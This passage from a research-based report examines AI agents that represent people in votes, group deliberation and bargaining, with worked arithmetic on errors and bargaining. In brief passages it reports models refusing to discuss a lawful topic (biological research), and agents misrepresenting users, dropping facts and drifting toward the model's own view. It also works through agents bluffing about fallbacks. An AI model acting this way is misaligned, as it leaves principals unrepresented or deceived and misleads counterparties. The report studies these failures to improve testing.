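The experiment replaced only the participants' critiques, which is probably the easiest part of the job, because the agent already had each participant's opinion on the same question in her own words. An agent that joins a discussion while Ruth is at work may have to produce the opinion as well. A model also estimated the payoffs, and nobody asked the participants whether they approved of the new statements. Jarrett and colleagues accept that human endorsement is the firmest basis for calling an agent representative. They built the agents to simulate discussions so that designers could improve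 a mechanism before using it, and they do not propose replacing people who are accountable for a decision with agents.

The reported loss is also an average over the people replaced. If four participants lose nothing and the fifth loses a lot, the average loss is small even though the fifth person's agent has failed her. The definition requires equality for every principal, so a tester should report the worst results along with the average.

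### Mechanisms that hardly respond

Agents can also pass an outcome test because what they do has little effect on the mechanism's result. Jarrett and colleagues had a separate, much larger model compare statements revised using the agents' critiques with those revised using the real ones. When agents replaced only one critique, even the weakest scored only 13% below the best possible result, compared with 30% below when agents replaced all the critiques. The researchers think this is because the mediator tends to disregard critiques that differ from the rest. An agent that leaves out Ruth's objection does no measurable harm if the mediator would have disregarded it anyway.

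Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, found a similar result in real votes. They gave language models profiles of people who had voted on how to spend a public budget in Aarau, Switzerland, and had the models fill in ballots for them. On a score that compares projects two at a time, the models' ballots were about 6% consistent with the voters' own, but the winning projects were about 70% consistent on average under two counting rules designed to represent voters proportionally. In American presidential elections, where the models chose between two candidates, individual choices were 84.5% consistent.

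Majumdar and colleagues see this as evidence that a fair counting rule can protect a result from the models' mistakes. It may well do so, but one of the two rules is also stable simply because it favours cheap projects that need few supporters. Under that rule, 84% of the winners stayed the same even when the researchers removed 80% of the voters. When a result barely changes without most of the voters, getting a similar result with agents is weak evidence of how well the agents represent anyone.

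A designer can check for this by running the mechanism a third time, with agents that know nothing about their principals. If the principals do about as well with these agents as with the informed ones, the designer can't use the test to tell a good agent from a bad one.

### When mistakes cancel and when they add up

In a large vote, the direction of the agents' mistakes matters more than their number. Suppose 1,000 people vote through agents on a fare increase, and 520 of them favour it. Each agent votes correctly 77% of the time, about the same as the best model in the Brazilian experiment that Gudiño-Rosero reports, and no agent's mistakes are related to another's. The expected number of yes votes is

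520 × 0.77 + 480 × 0.23 ≈ 511

where the second term counts opponents whose agents wrongly vote yes. Most of the mistakes cancel, but the yes side is now only 11 votes above half instead of 20. The standard deviation, which measures how far chance typically moves the total, is √(1,000 × 0.77 × 0.23), or about 13 votes. The fare increase therefore fails about one time in five, although most people want it.

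With 100,000 voters and the same level of support, the expected total is 1,080 votes above half, with a standard deviation of only 133, so the wrong side almost never wins. This is the best statistical argument for letting many mediocre agents vote.

The argument depends on the agents being equally accurate for both sides. Suppose instead that they are right for 70% of supporters and 80% of opponents. Their overall accuracy is about 75%, nearly the same as before, but the expected support is now

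0.52 × 0.70 + 0.48 × 0.20 = 0.46

With 1,000 voters, the fare increase fails more than 99 times in 100, and adding voters makes the wrong result more certain. These agents would pass the increase only if more than 60% of citizens supported it, so the difference in accuracy has in effect replaced majority rule with a 60% threshold that applies only to the increase's supporters.

Even when agents are equally accurate for both sides, their mistakes pull the result towards 50%, which can change the outcome if the rules require more than a simple majority. If 80% of citizens support a change to the town's charter and the agents are 77% accurate for both sides, the expected support is 0.80 × 0.77 + 0.20 × 0.23, or about 66%, just short of a two-thirds requirement. A larger electorate would not raise the expected percentage.

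In practice, nobody knows beforehand which way the agents will lean on a new question. The correlation between the agents' errors measures how much they lean the same way, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they move together perfectly. In the vote with 100,000 people, a correlation of 0.01 would give the yes share a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, while the expected lead over half is about 1 point. The wrong side would then win roughly 40% of the time. A correlation that small would be very hard to notice by comparing two agents.

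### Where shared mistakes come from

Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, offer a simple mathematical account of how a shared lean arises. In their model, an agent's expected position lies between its principal's real position and the model's prior, its assumption about what people in general want:

agent's position = λ × principal's position + (1 − λ) × prior

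The weight λ (lambda) runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the principal reveals more. Suppose citizens on average want to spend 60% of a transport budget on buses, the prior is 40%, and λ is 0.7 for everyone. The agents' average is then 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54%. It would still be 54% with a million agents, because the prior pulls every agent toward 40%.

Revealing preferences takes effort, so Chen and colleagues work out how much two people would reveal if each weighed that effort against the decision they would get. Someone whose views are close to the prior reveals nothing. If two people differ from the prior in the same direction, one may rely on the other to reveal their preferences, whereas people on opposite sides of the prior reveal more, to stop each other from moving the decision away from what they want. Agents may therefore do worse in ordinary use than in a study that pays participants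 to spend two hours describing themselves.

In this model, using agents instead of participating directly never reduces the group's total distance from the decision, but it can bring the decision closer to what one member wants. If the prior favours Ruth's side, she may be very pleased with a system that serves her neighbours badly, so the tester needs to know whether her neighbours are satisfied as well as whether she is.

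Experiments with real people suggest that shared mistakes are large enough to matter. In the studies by Peng and colleagues, the digital twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The researchers built twins of well over a thousand people, but they calculate that asking ten randomly chosen people would have given about as accurate an average.

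More detailed information about each person reduces the problem. Park and colleagues found an average difference of 0.31 standard deviations when the model had only demographics, and 0.16 when it had interviews and surveys. On a yes-or-no question that divides people almost evenly, 0.16 standard deviations would be 8 percentage points, enough to reverse a 52–48 vote if the error favoured the losing side. These errors don't have to favour one political side. On 92 questions related to ideology, the simulations built from interviews and surveys showed almost no overall shift towards liberal or conservative answers.

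Spreading the agents across several models would make the vote less dependent on one provider, but different models make many of the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Among human forecasters, it is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to agree more on their mistakes.

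Letting models vote on the answer doesn't fix this either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but it was often outvoted by others that gave the same wrong answer.

These tests use questions whose correct answers don't depend on who is asking. Agents' mistakes about what their principals, such as Ruth, want may be less closely related, since each agent has different notes about a different person. A designer shouldn't count on this, but can measure any shared lean directly by comparing the agents' total with their principals' total on each test question.

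### A test procedure

The designer first has to decide what the agent should do. Fulay and colleagues point out that most research compares agents with the preferences people express, which tests them only as delegates. If Ruth's mandate lets her agent judge whether a fare increase would pay for night buses, a vote that differs from hers isn't necessarily a mistake. Ruth would have to read the agent's explanation and decide whether the agent followed her reasons. The rest of the procedure assumes that the agent should choose as she would.

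Testers then ask a sample of principals to decide questions like those the agents will face, and hide the answers from the agents. The questions should be new, because old ones may be in a model's training data. In the studies by Peng and colleagues, twins showed a strong tendency to accept a preselected option in a classic experiment, but not in a new one the researchers had designed. The agents should also have only as much information as people will supply in ordinary use. If most users will stop after a ten-minute interview, a test with two-hour interviews will overstate how well the agents represent them.

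Measuring an agent's accuracy takes many answers. On a 30-question test, an agent that is right 77% of the time could easily score anywhere from about 62% to 92%. A short test can identify a terrible agent, but it can't show that Ruth's agent is better than her neighbour's. Testers get a more reliable figure by pooling the results of many agents, but it describes the system as a whole.

Testers should ask the principals the same questions again a couple of weeks later. Suppose Ruth answers 40 questions twice and gives the same answer to 32 of them. Testers can score her agent on those 32, because her own answers to the other eight changed. On questions like those eight, a good agent would ask her or abstain, and testers can check whether it does. Scoring the agent by dividing its accuracy by Ruth's consistency would hide which questions it got wrong.

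Testers should next compare agents' accuracy across groups defined by education, income, ethnicity and politics. They should also compare it between supporters and opponents on each question, because a difference between those two groups reversed the vote on bus fares. They would need about 300 of each to have a good chance of detecting a gap between 70% and 80% accuracy. Testers should also include groups where they don't expect a gap. In Park and colleagues' study, adding interviews and surveys widened the accuracy gap by religious attendance from 2.7 to 3.9 percentage points, although it narrowed others.

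For each question, the testers also subtract the principals' yes share from the agents' yes share. With 1,000 balanced and independent agents that are 77% accurate, chance alone would rarely make the two shares differ by more than 2.6 points on an evenly divided question. If they often differ by five points, the agents have a common lean, and a 52–48 result from them is too close to rely on. Designers should decide how large a lean they will accept before the test, because afterward they will be tempted to excuse whatever they find.

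Testers can check whether an agent's vote depends on chance by asking it the same question ten times, varying the wording and the order of the options. If it votes yes six times and no four times, its single official vote would be close to a coin toss. A consistent agent may still be wrong. Developers can make a model's answers nearly identical by turning down its randomness setting, but a biased agent will then make the same mistake in all ten runs.

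Agents that pass these tests are ready for an outcome test in the mechanism they will use. People who have already discussed an issue can't discuss it again for the first time, so testers should randomly assign similar groups to take part in person, send their agents, or send agents that know nothing about them. All three groups then rate the decision, and the testers compare the ratings, including those of the least satisfied people.

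The principal should make the final judgement. Ruth should see what her agent said and how it voted, and say whether she would have accepted this as her own contribution. People may approve of any well-written statement that seems reasonable, so the test needs decoys. The testers could show Ruth three unlabelled statements, one from her agent, one from a model that knows nothing about her, and one from the agent of somebody who disagrees with her. If she is equally happy to sign all three, her approval is weak evidence that her agent represents her.

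### Who runs the tests

A company that sells agents benefits when they test well. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) argues that whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation. The paper is about simulated populations that inform officials, but the argument is stronger for agents that cast votes. A town that buys agents should have somebody other than the seller test them, and neither the town nor the seller should choose which results to publish.

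Luo and colleagues set two other preconditions. Nobody should treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results, and the people simulated should help design and check them. Past records are a poor standard for testing these simulations because discrimination shaped the records. If an agent learns from years of low bus use in a poor district that its residents don't care about buses, a test against the same records will confirm that conclusion, even though the district may never have had a decent service. Residents could point this out if they helped choose the test questions. Luo and colleagues would count any conflict between the model and the residents' account as a failure of the model.

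They also want developers to publish and update a report on who built the simulation, how they validated it, why that validation was sufficient, and how others have used the simulation. For political agents, the report should include the accuracy for each group, the size of any lean the agents share, and the mechanism the testers used. A binding shareholder vote needs all of this, but a trial that only produces comments on a bus timetable hardly does.

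If nobody can validate a simulation for a group, Luo and colleagues would use it only for other groups and record the exclusion prominently. This works for a forecast, but when agents vote on people's behalf, it could leave the excluded group with no say. A town whose agents represent recent immigrants poorly, for example, would have to give those residents another way to take part, such as meetings with interpreters, and wait for their answers before deciding.

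## How agents deliberate and draft policy together

An agent may state Ruth's views accurately when a tester questions it alone but represent her badly in a discussion, where what it writes also depends on what the other agents have written. The two systems with the most evidence handle this differently. In the pluralistic agents study by Anthis and colleagues, five agents take turns to speak while the Policy Writer drafts a text. On Low and colleagues' platform, Habermolt, agents write opinions, propose statements for the whole group and rank the proposals, but never talk to each other.

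### From interview to final text

Both processes can begin with an interview, and the designer chooses how much it covers. In the pluralistic agents study, the interview is short and keeps to the topic. The agent lists the four priorities, asks how to divide the money, and asks two follow-up questions. The interview comes before the discussion so that people form a view before they hear the group's first speaker. On Habermolt, the agent writes what it learns into a memory, a single document that it uses in every deliberation. A user who sends her agent to a particular deliberation is interviewed about its topic, while an agent that joins on its own relies only on the memory.

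The designer also decides how much the agent's opening statement may add to the principal's words. Habermolt's instructions tell the agent to state its user's position in the first sentence and the strongest reason in the second, without hedging or presenting the other side. If the memory doesn't show a clear position, the agent should say that it has none. Anthis and colleagues let agents suggest what their principals would want, but forbid them to attribute to a principal any view she did not express.

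Anthis and colleagues allow each agent one message per round of discussion, because speaking time in human groups is often very uneven. The agents use aliases, and each sees its own principal's interview and everything said so far. An agent can't accept a proposal for its principal, but it can say that she would probably be content with it. If another agent disproves one of her reasons, her agent may argue for something else. Habermolt has no rounds, and its agents write their opinions without seeing anyone else's. They read the other opinions only when they propose a statement.

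The Policy Writer, which has neutral instructions, then writes a draft. When agents represent people, it reads the discussion but not the interviews. If Ruth's agent fails to mention that night buses should start before fares go up, the Policy Writer won't have that information. On Habermolt, any agent can add a proposal if it judges that the existing ones miss an important position.

The Policy Writer revises its draft after each round. It is told to make real changes, usually a shift of at least ten percentage points in one priority, unless the agents clearly favour the current version. This keeps the first draft from determining the result, though it may produce changes that nobody asked for. On Habermolt, a new proposal starts in the middle of every agent's ranking and stays there until that agent next runs and moves it.

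The Policy Writer's last draft becomes the final text without a vote by the agents. Habermolt's agents rank the proposals, and the platform picks a winner from their rankings using the Schulze method, which compares proposals in pairs. The winner can change whenever somebody joins or corrects an opinion, so a council that wanted to act on it would have to set a closing date.

### What happened on Habermolt

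Habermolt had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions, when Low and colleagues studied it. They scored how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, up to a maximum of 1, using software that turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. Opinions that agents wrote on their own averaged 0.745, and those that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is".

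Similar opinions may be accurate, since users may agree. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete one may already have more distinctive views. But two other comparisons suggest that part of the similarity comes from the language models. Agents with longer memories wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more alike. Agents that users ran on their own systems, presumably with a wider range of models, scored 0.747.

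Only 8 of 91 users corrected their agent's opinions. The few who explained what was wrong mostly wanted to soften a claim, restore a consideration the agent had left out, or replace expert prose with plainer language. For example, one correction changed the description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. The agents may have made some of these mistakes because they were instructed to leave out hedges and the other side of the argument. Opinions written this way are clear, but users with mixed feelings will not recognise them as their own. This evidence comes from only 12 exchanges between users and their agents, many of which followed an email pointing users to actions likely to misrepresent them.

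A correction changes the agent's memory, so it affects what the agent writes in future but not the opinions it has already submitted to similar deliberations.

### Statements to agree with and statements to act on

Low and Duys compare Habermolt's ranking to a popularity contest, which tends to produce bland statements that nobody objects to. To test whether another method would do better, Low and colleagues compared Habermolt's winning statements from ten deliberations with those from nine alternative methods.

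Two language models judged how representative and how actionable each statement was. For representativeness, a judge decided whether the statement fitted each agent's profile and opinion better than a baseline written by a single model. For actionability, the judge gave 1 for a bare principle, 3 for a concrete plan missing an important detail, and 5 for text that read like legislation. The table shows four of the ten methods.

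| Method | Preferred to the baseline (GPT judge / Claude judge) | Actionability (GPT judge / Claude judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank statements (Habermolt) | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model writes, with instructions to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| One model writes (the baseline) | 50% / 50% | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| One model writes 15 statements and agents rank them | 24% / 36% | 2.3 / 1.8 |

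Low and colleagues conclude that designers must trade representativeness against actionability. A statement has to stay close to what participants already share if everybody is to recognise it, and naming an institution and a deadline means taking a position some of them will reject. The GPT judge's scores fit this well, but the Claude judge's scores make the trade-off look small. The Claude judge scored the specific statement as almost as representative as Habermolt's and about twice as actionable. Nobody asked the principals, who could have settled the disagreement between the judges.

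The comparison also tested the worry that agents that both write and rank proposals may move away from their users' views to win votes. The methods that separated writing from ranking did worse than Habermolt on representativeness under both judges. However, Habermolt had an advantage because its agents had built up their proposals over weeks, while the alternatives started from scratch.

A possible compromise is to let the agents choose a winning text and then have a model rewrite it to be more specific. The principals would need to see the new version, because the added details may be what they disagree about.

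### How instructions change an agent's influence

Agents also agreed on wording easily in the pluralistic agents study. Anthis and colleagues first ran 1,000 deliberations in which agents for simulated people wrote rules for swarms of AI agents. The agents had agreed by the earliest round at which the Policy Writer could stop. The simulated people rated their own group's policy an average of 4.65 out of 5 for representing their perspective, and rated a policy from a group they had no part in 3.97. Many of the groups wrote similar policies, with 916 of the 1,000 requiring human approval for some kind of action.

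The researchers switched to budgets because giving more to one priority means giving less to another. They measured an agent's influence by how close the group's final budget came to the one its principal wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (|p₁ − g₁| + |p₂ − g₂| + |p₃ − g₃| + |p₄ − g₄|)

Here p is the percentage the principal wanted for each priority, and g is the percentage it got in the group's budget. If Ruth wants 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group chooses 25 for each, the differences add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

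In 5,947 deliberations, agents had more influence when they spoke later and when their principals told them to write longer messages, to be less cooperative or to state the percentages they wanted. Telling them to argue more analytically made no difference. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least, with GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in between.

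The researchers repeated the experiment with 6,000 deliberations in which every agent ran on a Gemini model. The table shows the size of each effect in these deliberations.

| Change | Effect on similarity, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten more words per message | +0.36 |
| One step less cooperative on a ten-step scale | +0.34 |
| Stating the preferred percentages | +2.45 |
| Demanding more than the preferred percentages | +2.12 |
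| Speaking one place later | +0.44 |

These effects are small, but so is the benefit of having an agent at all. The final budget was on average 75.0% similar to what the principal wanted, compared with 68.8% for budgets from groups where the principal had no agent, a difference of 6.2 points. Going from 5 to 100 words per message adds about 3.4 points, more than half of that difference. If the effects add up, a long-winded, stubborn agent that states numbers and speaks last would get almost 11 points more than a brief, friendly one that speaks first and gives no numbers.

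One plausible explanation is that a long message or an exact figure gives the Policy Writer more to put in its draft. Exaggeration worked less well than honest numbers in the main experiment, and the two did not differ significantly in the Gemini experiment. Ruth therefore has no reason to let her agent overstate her demands, at least with this mediator, but she has good reason to make it talkative and stubborn.

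It might be fair for people with detailed, strong opinions to have more influence. But anyone can tell an agent to write 100 words to gain influence, even if they don't care about the topic. If everyone did this, the advantage would probably shrink, leaving the group with longer messages and less cooperation.

An agent may also fail to take part because its model refuses to discuss the topic. The researchers planned 6,000 deliberations for the main experiment but lost 53 because models refused to discuss biological research. When an agent refuses to discuss a lawful topic, its principal is not represented on that topic.

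### The trial with people

In the trial described earlier, 746 people went through all three processes in random order. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated direct discussion 7.6 on average, discussion through an agent 6.9, and the single AI 6.1. On this scale, the agents closed only about half the gap between the single AI and direct discussion. The higher figure of 68% comes from a separate satisfaction questionnaire.

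Even in the direct discussion, participants talked only with AI agents, and one found "keeping up with the AI bots" difficult at first. In the single-AI process, the model read the participant's interview along with four from simulated people. When Anthis and colleagues asked participants whether they would prefer agents or a discussion with other humans, opinion was evenly divided, but the participants had tried only the agents.

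Most participants agreed that their agent had represented them accurately and had said only things they would have said. These judgements explained almost none of the preference for direct discussion, so a more accurate agent might not have changed it. Some participants wrote that they had no control once the interview was over, and another felt that their agent "was steamrolled."

The researchers randomly made some agents more cooperative than others. Participants with less cooperative agents viewed agents more favourably relative to direct discussion, perhaps because those agents pushed harder for what they wanted. People may therefore ask for stubborn agents even if they don't know that stubbornness increases influence.

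### Drift towards the model's own view

Agents that represent different people or parties can become more alike in their views as they talk. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) wrote life stories for 40 Republican and 40 Democratic agents and had them debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. After each round, the researchers privately asked each agent how serious it considered the problem. A third agent, whose only instruction was "You are an American", showed the model's default view.

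The partisan agents moved towards the model's default views, even without the third agent and even when two Republicans talked only to each other. People in like-minded groups, by contrast, tend to become more extreme. On every topic except immigration, the default was closer to the Democrats' views, and the Republican agents moved a long way towards it. To check the cause, the researchers trained a model on 2,000 answers from a Republican agent. The model's default shifted in a Republican direction, and the debaters' views shifted with it, even though their life stories stayed the same.

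Those experiments used GPT-3.5 and other older models, but newer models show the same tendency. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents opposing positions and different facts about moral dilemmas and news stories, then let them talk for three rounds. The agents converged, and their final positions still depended on the position the model gives without any instructions.

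The agents also stopped mentioning important facts. Wan and colleagues marked the facts whose omission could change someone's judgement and counted how many still appeared in the agents' messages. By the third round, groups running on GPT-4.1 had dropped 53% to 73% of them. Groups running on the newer Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 had dropped 22% to 38%. A fact counts as dropped if no agent repeats it in the latest round, so a mediator that rereads the whole discussion could still find it.

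*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that groups of agents running on some model families finish outside the range of opinions they started with. If Ruth's agent begins by supporting a 5% fare increase and her neighbour's a 10% increase, agents from these model families might settle on 12% rather than compromise on a figure in between.

More discussion doesn't seem to restore disagreement. *The Social Laboratory* (2025) measured how similar agents' final positions were in 362 debates, using a small Llama model and no instruction to agree. The average similarity was 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven.

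A different test, by Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, compares groups of agents with citizens' assemblies. It covers 1,980 discussions among five agents on 12 topics that real assemblies had considered. Before and after each discussion, the agents rated arguments about the topic and ranked the possible policies. The same questions had gone to the human participants, and their answers allow a score called the Deliberative Reason Index:

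DRI = 1 − 2 × average of |c − r|

For each pair of participants, c is the correlation between their ratings of the arguments, and r is the correlation between their rankings of the policies. Suppose Ruth and her neighbour have a correlation of 0.8 on the arguments but only 0.2 on the policies. As a group of two they score 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2, because they agree about the arguments but not about which policies those arguments support. With correlations of 0.2 and 0.1 they would score 0.8, even though they agree on very little. A group scores well on the index when its members understand why they disagree, even if they don't reach a consensus.

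The agents were as respectful as people and justified their claims equally well, but their scores on this index rose only slightly, mostly on practical questions and seldom on ethically contested ones. Their answers were only about a third as varied as those of the human groups at the start. A polite, well-argued transcript is therefore weak evidence that the agents have taken each other's reasons into account.

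Human participants moved closer together during a discussion, while Flechtner's agents moved slightly apart. Different starting points may explain this contrast. Wan and colleagues assigned their agents opposite positions, which left plenty of room to converge, whereas Flechtner's agents mostly began close together. Flechtner's agents also didn't represent particular people, and agents that have interviewed different citizens might begin with a wider range of views.

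### Biases that appear only in a group

A group of agents can also develop a preference that none of its members has. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) showed this in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* with a game for 24 agents. The software repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list. They gain points if the letters match and lose points if they don't. Each agent has a record of its last five rounds but isn't told that it belongs to a larger group.

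The groups still settled on a single letter, usually within 15 rounds. No letter was better than another, so each should have won about equally often, but some won far more often. This happened even with models whose agents had shown no preference on their first move.

The bias came from how agents reacted to their early games. They nearly always repeated a letter that had just matched and switched after a failure. After two failed games, however, their reactions depended on the letters involved. In one such situation, agents chose M 85% of the time, but when M and Q were swapped throughout, they chose Q only 45% of the time. M therefore matched more often in later games, and more agents adopted it.

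*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) later found that, besides creating biases, interaction between agents strengthened those that single agents already had and sometimes led a group to choose a word its members had disfavoured at first. The size and direction of the bias varied between models. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) describes the group's choice as a function of how biased a single agent is and how strongly the agents influence each other.

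These games reward agents only for matching, and the choices have no political content. An agent with firm instructions is probably harder to sway. The risk is likely to be greatest when the process also rewards agreement and the agents are settling details that no principal mentioned, such as whether the night buses should start in March or April. Testing each agent alone would miss this kind of bias. A designer can look for it by running the same discussion many times with the options renamed or reordered, which is easy with agents but impossible with people.

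### Remedies tested and proposed

Anthis and colleagues used a random speaking order, which is easy to arrange. It gives every agent the same chance of speaking last, but one agent still has the advantage of doing so in each discussion. Flechtner drew a new order within each round, and the agents' views were still much less varied than people's. Giving the agents personas didn't reproduce the human pattern either.

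Wan and colleagues compared three arrangements, in which messages went to every agent, along a chain, or through a branching tree. With GPT-4.1, sending every message to every agent preserved somewhat more of the important facts, but the losses were large in all three arrangements.

The evidence for mixing models is indirect and not very encouraging. Habermolt's externally run agents were no more varied than its own, and the budget experiments show that some models have more influence than others. With a mix, Ruth's influence could depend on which company's model her agent uses. A mix might still counter group biases, since their direction varies between models, but this is a conjecture.

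Fine-tuning has had some success in keeping agents' behaviour consistent. *Point of Order* (2025) trained models to imitate speakers in civic meetings and measured how much their behaviour changed between the early and late parts of a long simulation. On one measure, the average change fell from 0.128 to 0.080, and results improved in 12 of 18 comparisons. The method needs examples of how a person speaks in meetings, so it suits a councillor with years of transcripts better than it suits Ruth.

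*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an earlier finding that instructions encouraging debate made agents less consistent with the characters they were playing.

Designers can remove some of the unequal influence by setting how agents behave instead of letting principals choose. In their trial with people, Anthis and colleagues gave every agent the same short message length. Designers could also fix one level of cooperativeness for all agents and have every agent state its principal's percentages. If principals agreed to share their interviews, the Policy Writer could read those too, so that a condition the agent forgot would still reach the draft. Anthis and colleagues didn't compare any of these rules with the alternative, so how much they would help is unknown.

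Anthis and colleagues propose two further remedies, which they say are untested. The first is a speaking budget that would let each agent speak a limited number of times, such as ten, whenever it chose. Agents might then save their turns for the end, when messages seem to count most, so the budget would probably need a limit on late messages. The second is to divide a large number of agents into committees that discuss and revise each other's proposals. Far more people could then have an agent in the process, but each committee would depend on the previous one's text, and any fact missing from that text would be hard to recover.

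## How agents bargain for voters and parties

When principals want different things and no argument will change that, their agents can still bargain. Each side gives up something it cares about less in exchange for something it cares about more.

Suppose a parliament has two parties, G and T, and neither can pass a bill without the other's votes. G values a climate bill at +10 and a tax bill at −3. T values the climate bill at −4 and the tax bill at +9. Zero means the law stays as it is. If the parties vote on each bill separately, T blocks the climate bill and G blocks the tax bill. If they agree to pass both, G gets 10 − 3 = 7 and T gets 9 − 4 = 5. Political scientists call this exchange logrolling.

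A bargaining agent needs to know how much its side values each outcome as well as why, for example how much of the climate bill G would give up to avoid the tax bill. For a party, these values are averages across its lawmakers. If a third of G's lawmakers value the tax bill at −15 and the rest at +3, the average is −3, but that third loses from the deal and may vote against it even after G's agent has signed.

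### Fallbacks and the Nash solution

How much a party can demand depends on what it gets if the talks fail. The two sides' fallbacks together make up the disagreement point, which in this example is zero for both. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that makes this product as large as possible:

(u_G − d_G) × (u_T − d_T)

Here u is what a party gets from the deal and d is its fallback, so each bracket is the party's gain from agreeing. Nash showed that only this rule meets four conditions. The deal should leave no joint gains unused, and it should treat the parties alike if their positions are alike. It shouldn't depend on the units in which each party measures its payoffs, or change when somebody removes options the parties wouldn't have chosen anyway.

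If the parties can also pass weaker versions of the bills, they have many possible deals. If both fallbacks are zero, the Nash solution is still to pass both bills in full, which gives a product of 7 × 5 = 35.

Now suppose T can show that a third party has offered it a deal worth 3. If the parties pass the whole tax bill and a share c of the climate bill, G gets 10c − 3 and T gets 9 − 4c, so the product is

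(10c − 3) × (6 − 4c)

This is largest when c is 0.9. The parties cut the climate bill to 90%, which gives G a payoff of 6 and T a payoff of 5.4. T gains 0.4 and G loses 1, although nobody's opinion of either bill has changed.

G may be unable to check whether the third party's offer exists. The table shows what happens if T has no other offer but G believes the fallback that T's agent claims.

| Fallback T claims | Share of the climate bill passed | G gets | T gets |
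|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 90% | 6 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 65% | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| 7 | 40% | 1 | 7.4 |
| 8 | No deal | 0 | 0 |

Overstating its fallback helps T until it claims too much. G needs at least 30% of the climate bill to break even, which leaves T with at most 7.8, so the talks fail if T claims a fallback of 8. G's agent can bluff too. If both agents claim a fallback of 6, no version of the deal meets both claims, and the parties lose an agreement worth 7 and 5.

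### Offers, counteroffers and patience

Nash's formula gives a result but doesn't describe how the two sides reach it. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a negotiation in which two sides take turns proposing how to divide something, such as a regional fund, that is worth less to them the longer they take to agree. If the discount factor δ (delta) is 0.9, getting €1 million in the next round is worth €900,000 now.

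The side that hears an offer can refuse and make its own proposal in the next round. It should therefore accept any offer that is at least as good as the proposer's share one round later. If a proposer can keep a share s, then

1 − s = δs, so s = 1 / (1 + δ)

With δ at 0.9, the side that proposes first keeps about 53%. If the sides differ in patience, the first proposer's share is

s₁ = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

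A first proposer with a δ of 0.8 keeps only 36% against an opponent with a δ of 0.9. The advantage of going first shrinks as rounds get shorter, so it is little help to agents that exchange offers in seconds, but the advantage of patience remains. A language model doesn't get tired of waiting, but T will still do badly if it needs its tax bill before a spring election and G knows it.

Both theories in their basic form assume that each side knows the other's payoffs. When it doesn't, a negotiator may refuse an offer to show that it has a good fallback, which causes delay even between sensible negotiators. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) uses a version of the theory with private information to judge agents that buy from suppliers. The theory predicts when the two sides should agree and how they should divide the gains. Comparing an agent's results with these predictions shows whether it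 created value, handed it to the other side, or destroyed it by delaying or by accepting a deal worse than no deal. A parliament could test a party's agent the same way on invented bills with known payoffs before giving it real ones.

### Losers who aren't at the table

Suppose the deal between G and T also affects a group of residents with no agent in the talks, who lose 6 from the climate bill and 8 from the tax bill. The parties gain 12 in total and the residents lose 14, so the deal leaves the three groups worse off by 2 overall. Two flawless agents would still sign it, because neither Nash's formula nor Rubinstein's includes the residents.

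If the residents had an agent with a veto, there would be no deal, because G and T can't pay 14 in compensation out of gains of 12. Most groups won't get a veto, and if everyone had one, almost nothing would pass. A designer can at least require the agents to publish, before anyone ratifies the deal, an estimate of who outside the talks would lose from it. Adding up the payoffs assumes that one point means the same to G, T and the residents. The Nash solution doesn't require that assumption, and people will certainly dispute it.

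### A tournament of negotiators

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) reports the largest experiment so far, in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Each agent negotiated with every other, in about 120,000 negotiations overall. In one scenario, the agents bargained over the price of a chair and nothing else. In the others, a landlord bargained with a tenant and a recruiter with a job candidate over several issues, so the agents could concede on one issue in return for a gain on another, which is called logrolling.

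All the agents ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so the differences came from the instructions. The researchers had another model score each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and competitiveness). Warm agents got less from each deal than other agents did, but they reached agreement more often, so they still earned more overall in the scenarios with several issues. Dominant agents got more from each deal but created less value for the two sides together.

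In the two-bill example, an agent that gets T 5.4 points in 80% of its negotiations and nothing in the rest averages 4.3 points, while one that settles for 5 points in 95% of them averages nearly 4.8. This complicates the finding by Anthis and colleagues that uncooperative agents had more influence on a group's budget. The Policy Writer always produced a budget, so uncooperative agents never risked getting nothing.

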